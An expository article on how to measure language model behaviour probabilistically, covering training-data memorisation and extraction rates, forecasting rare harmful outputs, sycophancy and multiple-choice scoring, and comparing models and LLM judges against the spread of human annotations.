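Language models memorise parts of their training data, including private details and copyrighted text. The standard test splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the second part exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, calculated the probability of the second part instead:

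$$p_z = \prod_t p(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

The product runs over the tokens $z_t$ of the second part, each with all the earlier tokens of the passage as its context. One run of the model over the whole passage gives every factor, so this requires no sampling. The formula for $n$ outputs then converts $p_z$ into the number of attempts someone would need to obtain the text. They used top-k sampling with $k = 40$, which draws each token from only the 40 most probable.

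Greedy decoding can miss memorised text, as it did with one passage in Pythia 12B. The correct token ranked first at 36 positions in a row, but second at the next. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token and never returned to the original text. If the model had chosen the second-ranked token, every remaining token would have ranked first. Under sampling, the model reproduces the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

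Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the models' training data. They used 50 tokens of each email as the prompt and the next 50 as the target.

| Model | Reproduced by greedy decoding | Possible under sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The last column is five to seven times the greedy rate, but it counts every email with a probability above zero. Some of these would take an impractical number of attempts to produce, and a model can occasionally produce a predictable passage it has never seen. A stricter count includes only emails with at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts. This gives 4.4% for the smaller model, still more than three times the greedy rate. The same count for emails outside the training data was 0.3%, so chance explains little of the difference.

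The greedy rate also overstates what someone who samples only a few times would see. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing didn't reach the greedy rate of 1.3% until about 17 attempts. The share with at least a 99.9% chance didn't reach it until about 169. Both figures correspond to a probability of about 4% per attempt, so about 1.3% of the emails had at least that probability of appearing in a single attempt.

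The two measures also ranked two models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling, whatever the number of attempts. A developer who wanted the model less likely to leak these emails would have chosen GPT-Neo based on the greedy test and Pythia based on sampling.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the calculation to models that can fill in tokens in orders other than left to right. It multiplies together the probabilities of recovering each token at the step where the model fills it in.

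### Individual books and average rates

An average over many passages can hide the few works that a model has memorised almost completely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training.

They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, because it requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted passage.

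The table shows coverage at three higher cut-offs for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model and book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
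| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Coverage is computed from a probability, but it is a threshold summary, so it depends on the cut-off. For Llama 3.1 70B, raising the cut-off from 1% to 50% halves the coverage of *Harry Potter*. The difference between the two books is large enough to remain at any of these cut-offs.

Llama 3.1 70B reached the 0.1% standard on only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and most of the 200 books had little coverage. But the model had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*, so the average alone could make memorisation look rarer than it is for some books. Copyright cases usually concern particular works, so the figure for each book is more relevant than the average.

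The coverage test supplies 50 tokens of the real text each time, so high coverage doesn't mean that a user can easily obtain the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to generate *Harry Potter* from its opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step instead of only one. Every later prompt consisted of the model's own output, except for chapter headings, which they inserted whenever the model tried to stop. This produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1.

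Beam search is deterministic, so this was a single output, and it proved that the model could reproduce the book. A single output that fails to reproduce a book is much weaker evidence that the model cannot do so, since another decoding method or a few more attempts might succeed.

### Near copies

Measuring the probability of an exact copy can still miss memorised text, because one changed comma counts as a failure. Exact match causes the same problem in tests of arithmetic. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts outputs that differ from the original by up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. The table gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages extracted from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data.

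| Test | Exact copies only | Near copies included |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Switching from the greedy output to probabilities more than doubled the rate for exact copies. Also counting near copies raised the greedy rate by slightly more. With both changes, the rate was about four times that of the standard test.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gave the exact text a probability of 14%, but the exact text and its near copies together had a probability of at least 72%. In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from the novel reached the 0.1% standard only when near copies counted. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero, because top-k sampling gives zero probability to every token outside the top 40, and one such token makes the probability of the whole passage zero. Sometimes the exact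 text and a near copy differed only by a space after a dash.

Calculating the exact total probability of all near copies is impractical, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with just two tokens replaced. Cooper and colleagues used a form of beam search to find the most probable variants and added up their probabilities. The sum can't exceed the true total, so the near-copy rates in the bottom row are minimums. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

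### When a high probability indicates memorisation

Some text is easy to predict without having seen it, so a study of memorisation also needs to measure how probable new text is. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from articles written after its training ended. With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.54% of the training passages. It did so for about 1.84% of the new passages, so predictability alone could explain roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

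Greedy decoding therefore seems to show ten times as much memorisation with short targets as with long ones, but using probabilities reverses this result. Cooper and colleagues set a cut-off for each length that only about 0.1% of new passages exceeded. Subtracting that 0.1% from the share of training passages above the cut-off left 2.64% for 50-token targets and 1.06% for ten-token targets. The model often gives ten-token targets in new text a high probability, so the cut-off for short targets has to be very high, and few memorised passages exceed it.

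They also compared books from the training data with later books by the same authors. After removing quotations from older works, they used the highest probability of any passage in each later book as a cut-off. For Llama 3.1 70B, these cut-offs ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$, far below the 0.1% in the earlier study. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

Hardly any of the passages near such a cut-off would appear in practice. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ needs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a 95% chance of appearing verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractable" only if it passes the comparison with new text and is likely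 to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

The 68.5% is less certain than the Wikipedia results because it depends on one comparison book. An unusually predictable sentence in that book would raise the cut-off, and a book with less predictable prose would lower it. The false-positive rate is also unknown, since the later book isn't a random sample of new text. But the 12.3% doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, because those passages have probabilities of at least 0.00003, many orders of magnitude above it.

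### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

The same reasoning applies to unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of a secret from 0.90 to 0.01. The greedy output no longer contains the secret, so the model would pass a test of one output. Someone who samples 300 times still has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore evaluates unlearning on the distribution of outputs instead of a single output.

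Users will send a model far more queries than any pre-release test contains, and some will be much more likely to produce a harmful output than anything in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how risky the worst of these queries will be. They measure the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, even if every output they have seen was harmless, and then extrapolate from the riskiest test queries.

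Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-b}$$

with positive constants $b$ and $c$, which they estimate from the ten riskiest test queries. The formula means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the negative logarithm by the same factor. Here is an invented example in which that factor is two-thirds:

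| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | $10^{-6}$ |
| 1,000 (measured) | $10^{-4}$ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | $10^{-1.78}$, or 0.017 |

A test of 1,000 queries with one output each would almost certainly not show the behaviour here, but the forecast is that some query will produce it about once in 60 attempts.

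Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

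The forecasts assume that users' queries resemble the test queries. An attacker who finds a new type of request would break this assumption. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a particular harmful text or keyword. This is quicker to calculate than the probability of any useful harmful answer, but the two don't always match.

### Agreement with the user

The choice between counting and averaging sometimes makes no difference. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic reported that large base models, which have had no chat training, show strong sycophancy, meaning that they favour answers that agree with the user's stated opinion. A later re-test on OpenAI's base models found very little sycophancy. On questions about language research, two of the models, davinci and davinci-002, gave the agreeing answer an average probability of about 54%.

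But the Anthropic study had counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one, while the re-test had averaged its probability. A model that gives the agreeing answer a probability of 0.54 on every question would score 54% on the re-test's measure but 100% on the Anthropic study's. Counting could therefore have made a small preference look very strong.

Repeating the re-test's analysis with the count gave results very similar to the averages. The models evidently didn't lean slightly towards agreement on every question, because the count would have been much higher if they had. The difference between the two companies' results must have another cause, such as the models themselves or how the researchers prompted them.

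### When the first token is not the answer

Researchers often calculate a model's answer to a multiple-choice question from the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply. This works for a model that starts with a letter, but chat models often start with something else. Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.90, A 0.06, B 0.02, and C and D 0.01 each. A has 60% of the probability assigned to the four letters, so the test records A as the model's answer. If "I" usually begins "I can't answer that", the model refuses about nine times out of ten.

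*My Answer is C* (2024) compared chat models' first-token results with their written answers and concluded that the first token heavily misrepresents the written answer. The problem was especially serious for sensitive questions, where refusals are likely. First-token results also depended more on prompt format and showed more bias towards particular options.

*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when the researchers altered the questions. Where the two kinds of answer matched, they were about equally stable, but this happened only for Mistral among the models tested. Both papers recommend reading the written answer.

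The first-token test goes wrong because it measures the probability of a letter in one position, while the researcher wants the probability of an answer wherever it appears. Researchers can estimate that probability by sampling many complete replies, rather than relying on a single output, and classifying each one. Refusals can be a separate category.

### Models that reason before they answer

For a model that writes out its reasoning first, the probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ depends on every piece of reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

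$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

A model can reason in far too many ways for us to add up all their probabilities. Looking at only one line of reasoning can be misleading, even if it faithfully explains the answer. Suppose a model can start a problem in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first always leads to answer A, and the other two always lead to B. Greedy decoding takes the first way and answers A, although B has a probability of 0.6. The final token would have a probability close to 1, because the reasoning has already settled the answer by then. That probability measures the model's confidence after one line of reasoning and doesn't account for the others.

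In practice, one can estimate an answer's probability by sampling $k$ complete replies and calculating the fraction that give that answer. As with benchmark accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$, where $p$ is the answer's true probability.

| True probability | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

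A hundred samples are enough to tell a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.8, but for a probability of 0.01 the standard error is about as large as the probability. In their work on near copies, Cooper and colleagues estimate that measuring a probability of 0.001 reliably takes about 100,000 samples, which gives a standard error of 0.0001, a tenth of the true value.

The formula fails if the behaviour never appears in the sample. An estimate of zero for $p$ gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. A better summary is the largest probability that could plausibly have produced no cases, which is about $3/k$ at 95% confidence. Seeing no cases in 300 samples rules out probabilities above about 1%, but a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% would go unseen in 74% of such tests.

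If the answer's probabilities are available, averaging $P(a \mid x, r)$ over the sampled reasoning can be more precise than counting answers. Suppose each line of reasoning is equally likely to give B a probability of 0.7 or 0.5. With 100 samples, the standard error is 0.049 for counting and 0.010 for averaging. Averaging has no advantage in the example with three ways to start, because the model's line of reasoning fully determines its answer.

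Sampling a model several times on each benchmark question reduces the error from randomness in its answers, but not the error from testing a limited number of questions. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score on those questions has a standard error of 5 points with one sample per question and 1.6 points with ten.

Sampling is also the only option when a provider returns text without probabilities. Some providers return only a few probabilities, which may not include the one a researcher needs. For the chat model text-davinci-003, OpenAI's interface listed only the five most probable tokens, and the answer that disagreed with the user was often missing. A missing token can't be more probable than the least probable one listed, so if that one has a probability of 0.005, the missing token's probability is at most 0.005. This may be precise enough for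 a question with two options. For a memorised passage of 50 tokens, one missing token means the probability of the whole text could be anywhere between zero and an upper limit.

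## The most common answer versus the spread of human answers

People disagree about whether a comment is toxic, a summary is fluent or one sentence follows from another, but datasets often store only the answer that most annotators chose. This label is already a threshold summary, because 51 votes out of 100 produce the same label as 100 out of 100. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a growing literature arguing that a single majority label can discard meaningful information.

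### Agreement and fit on a 60/40 question

Majority-label accuracy is the share of questions on which a model gives the most common human answer. Distributional measures compare the model's probability for each answer with the share of people who chose it, using KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence or total variation.

Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no". A model that says "yes" with probability $q$ matches a randomly chosen person with probability

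$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is highest when $q = 1$, so the best way to match individuals is to give the majority answer every time.

| Model's probability of "yes" | Matches the majority | Matches a random person | TV from people | JS from people (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 52% | 0 | 0 |

The first model agrees with more individuals, but it simulates a population in which nobody says "no", so the KL divergence from the human answers to the model's answers is infinite. The second model reproduces the population's distribution of answers exactly but matches fewer individuals, because it doesn't predict which of them would say "no".

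Using a majority label as the reference also makes agreement look higher. The model that always says "yes" matches 60% of individuals, but it matches the majority of three random people 65% of the time and the majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found this pattern in real annotations, where language models generally agreed more with the majority vote of three human coders than with the individual coders.

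### When the answers have an order

Many survey questions have ordered answers, such as a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". KL, Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation ignore this order. The Wasserstein distance takes it into account. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of answers in the first $k$ of $K$ categories, then

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average number of steps that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On a five-point scale, moving 10% of people from "strongly agree" to "agree" gives a distance of 0.1, and moving them to "strongly disagree" gives 0.4. Total variation is 0.1 in both cases.

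Huang and Lee (November 2026) used this measure in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* to test how well language models can stand in for survey respondents. They gave three models the sex, age, education, income, religion and party identification of each of 340 people from the 2022 General Social Survey, a large survey of US residents. The models predicted each person's answers to two questions, one on whether vaccines are safe (five options) and one on how much confidence the person had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines (three options).

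The table shows the answers to the vaccine safety question with the basic prompt. Total variation is calculated here from the published percentages.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Wasserstein | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 35.9% | 34.4% | 25.6% | 3.2% | 0.9% | | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.2% | 31.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 42.4% | 5.3% | 32.1% | 1.5% | 0.56 | 0.37 |
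| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.9% | 63.2% | 1.2% | 12.6% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The two distances rank the models in opposite orders. GPT-5.4-mini puts the fewest people in the wrong category, but its errors average about two steps, while Gemini's are mostly one step. The size of the error matters for a question about how strongly people agree, so Wasserstein distance is the better choice.

All three models almost never predicted the neutral answer, although a quarter of respondents gave it. An ordinary regression on the same six variables had a Wasserstein distance of only 0.16.

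### Prompts that raise agreement

Huang and Lee then tried six versions of the prompt. They put party identification first, in the middle or last in the profile, and wrote the profile either casually ("You are a 45 years old male...") or formally, as a list. They ran each version three times per person and question, and used the most common of the three answers as the prediction.

Their measure of agreement with individuals was quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones:

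$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{D}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between predicted and actual answers, and $D$ is what MSE would be if the predictions were unrelated to the answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. $D$ grows when predictions become more spread out, so kappa can rise even if the errors don't shrink. For example, if MSE rises from 0.60 to 0.62 while $D$ rises from 0.90 to 1.00, kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.38.

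The table gives the results of two prompt changes for the question about confidence in the government. A negative change in distance means a better match to the population.

| Change to the basic prompt | Model | Change in kappa | Change in Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | GPT-5.4-mini | +0.057 | −0.074 |
| Formal style | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.078 | +0.038 |
| Formal style | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.039 | −0.088 |
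| Formal style, party first | GPT-5.4-mini | +0.180 | −0.129 |
| Formal style, party first | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.134 | −0.009 |
| Formal style, party first | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.073 | −0.065 |

The formal style improved Claude's agreement with individuals (95% interval 0.032 to 0.125) but made its simulated population less accurate (0.003 to 0.076). Both measures improved for the other two models.

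Kappa rarely improved while the distribution measure got worse. Huang and Lee made four comparisons between prompts for each model and question, 24 in all. Kappa rose in 23 of them. The distribution measure also improved in 21 of those and got worse in the other two. Both of these exceptions involve Claude's answers about the government under the formal style. One puts party identification last and the other averages over its three positions, so they overlap. Only the averaged result (+0.036, interval 0.008 to 0.066) remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

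Even in that case, the rise in agreement is open to question. Claude's kappa rose by 0.046, but its mean squared error rose slightly, by 0.017, so the gain came from changes in the spread and average of its predictions, not from smaller errors. With party identification last, its average error fell, but the worsening in its distribution narrowly missed significance after correction. The study is therefore better evidence that the two measures can diverge than that they often do.

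The effect on Claude seems real. It appeared with all three formal wordings Huang and Lee tried, and it differed significantly from the effects on the other two models. A follow-up experiment tested the list layout and the formal wording separately. The list raised Claude's kappa by 0.063 and reduced its distance by 0.090. The wording increased the distance by 0.137 but hardly changed kappa, so a measure of agreement alone would not have shown the harm.

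Measuring only agreement can also miss a change. On the vaccine safety question, no change in kappa survived the correction, but the formal style with party first reduced the distance for all three models, by 0.13 to 0.31. Huang and Lee defined their comparisons after seeing some of the results and tested only two questions, on a sample that isn't nationally representative. They recommend checking individual predictions and the overall distribution separately, against real respondents.

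### Choosing an automated judge

Companies often use one language model to rate another's output, and they choose this judge by how well it agrees with human raters. The raters usually have to pick one answer, even if they think two are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this forced choice can lead a company to select a worse judge.

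Suppose raters have to say whether a comment is toxic, and 30% of them think either answer would be reasonable. When they have to choose one, those 30% all say "not toxic". Judge A interprets the comment exactly as the raters do, but chooses "toxic" when both answers seem reasonable. Judge B never considers both answers reasonable.

| | Only "toxic" reasonable | Both reasonable | Only "not toxic" reasonable | Says "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" |
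|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

Judge B matches people's forced choices perfectly, in both the majority answer and the full distribution. But if a platform wants to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, it should remove this one, and only judge A would lead it to do so.

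Switching from majority labels to KL doesn't solve this problem, because forced choices don't record which other answers a rater considers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information can't be recovered unless the instructions settle every case of doubt, for example by adding a "maybe" option for when both answers are reasonable. Otherwise, they recommend asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable, then comparing how often people and the judge accept each answer.

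The experiments covered 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with nine commercial models as judges. Judges selected by standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the recommended method. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity, but forced-choice agreement ranked it seventh. The judge ranked first, Claude Sonnet 3.5, was 30% less consistent than Mistral Small with people's decisions about what to filter out.

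However, the human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted. They varied the chance that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. KL from people's forced choices to the judge's was the best forced-choice measure overall, and did better than KL in the other direction. When the chance was below roughly 20 to 30%, it was nearly as good as the recommended method. The loss in a real task therefore depends on this chance, which most datasets don't record. In the simulations, collecting both forced choices and all acceptable answers for 100 items recovered most of the recommended method's benefit.

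### Matching a hundred annotators

ChaosNLI is a common test of whether models can reproduce human disagreement. For each of its sentence pairs, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of estimating these people's answers for 341 pairs.

| Estimate | KL | TV |
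|---|---|---|
| Original single label | 9.288 | 0.435 |
| Labels from four experts | 3.604 | 0.296 |
| Equal shares for all three answers | 0.364 | 0.350 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.231 | 0.260 |
| Llama 3 70B, given the experts' labels and reasons | 0.212 | 0.245 |

The single label is the worst estimate by either measure. By KL, the four experts are ten times worse than equal shares, which use no information about the sentences, but by total variation the experts are better. The single label and the four experts often leave an answer with no votes, which would make KL infinite, so the KL values of 9.288 and 3.604 presumably depend on the small number used in place of zero.

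Chen and colleagues calculated the Llama probabilities in the table at a temperature of 20. This gave the models an advantage because it evened out the probabilities, so answers rarely had a probability near zero. Chen and colleagues also found that two sets of estimates could be about equally close to the human distributions but produce quite different classifiers when used as training data. Average distance per item doesn't show whether a model can identify the items people disagree about.

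More recent results suggest that models still don't match the spread of human answers well. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models voted on ChaosNLI items. The total variation distance between their votes and the human answers averaged 0.192 on the third of items with the least human disagreement and 0.345 on the third with the most. Majority-label accuracy was also worse on the items with more disagreement, so both measures lead to the same conclusion here. Some of the increase in distance comes from having only nine votes. Nine people drawn at random from a population split evenly between three answers would differ from it by about 0.18 on average. But 0.345 is well above that, which suggests that the models tend to agree with each other where people don't.

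In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a judge model predicted the distribution of human answers directly. Its error was three times what random selection of annotators would produce, although its stated confidence averaged over 90 out of 100. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that larger models were more confident than smaller ones but differed more from human annotators.

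### The case for a single label

Some uses require only a single decision, such as whether a moderator should remove a comment. It makes no difference to the moderator whether 80% or 95% of people consider the comment toxic. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, following the majority is the best policy. If leaving up a toxic comment is twice as bad as removing a harmless one, the moderator should remove anything that more than a third of people consider toxic. The moderator still needs only a yes or no, but the majority label gives the wrong answer for a comment that 40% consider toxic.

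A distribution can also produce a better single score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that a judge's average rating, weighted by the probability it gives each rating, consistently worked better than its most probable rating. If a judge gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, its most probable rating is 3 but its average is 3.85.

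The strongest practical objection to using human distributions is that most datasets have only a few annotators per item. On the 60/40 question, three annotators can only produce "yes" shares of 0, 33, 67 or 100%. A model that assigns "yes" exactly 60% matches the population, but its total variation distance from such samples would average 0.23. With 100 annotators, this average falls to about 0.04. Majority labels from three annotators are noisy too, since most of the three will choose the population's minority answer 35% of the time.

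A labelling budget isn't always best spent on more labels for the same items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work by Dorner and Hardt showing that, for some comparisons between two options, a large enough budget is better spent on labelling new items. When the aim is to estimate distributions, extra labels help most where little is known. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty*, each of the judge's predictions was worth about five human labels. Sending extra annotators to the items with the least evidence reduced error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for the items with the highest entropy. High entropy may reflect real disagreement between people, which more labels won't change. Counting the labels each item already had worked just as well.

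Some disagreement is also error. Suppose a question has one defensible answer out of three options. Of 100 annotators, 91 give that answer and nine click at random, three on each option. The recorded shares are 94%, 3% and 3%. A model that always gives the right answer then has a total variation of 0.06 and an infinite KL from the annotators, while a model that reproduces the recorded shares, mistakes included, gets a perfect score. More annotators would not fix this, because the careless clicks would remain in the shares. The four experts' labels in Chen and colleagues' comparison came from VariErr, a dataset in which annotators explain their labels so that researchers can separate reasonable disagreement from mistakes.
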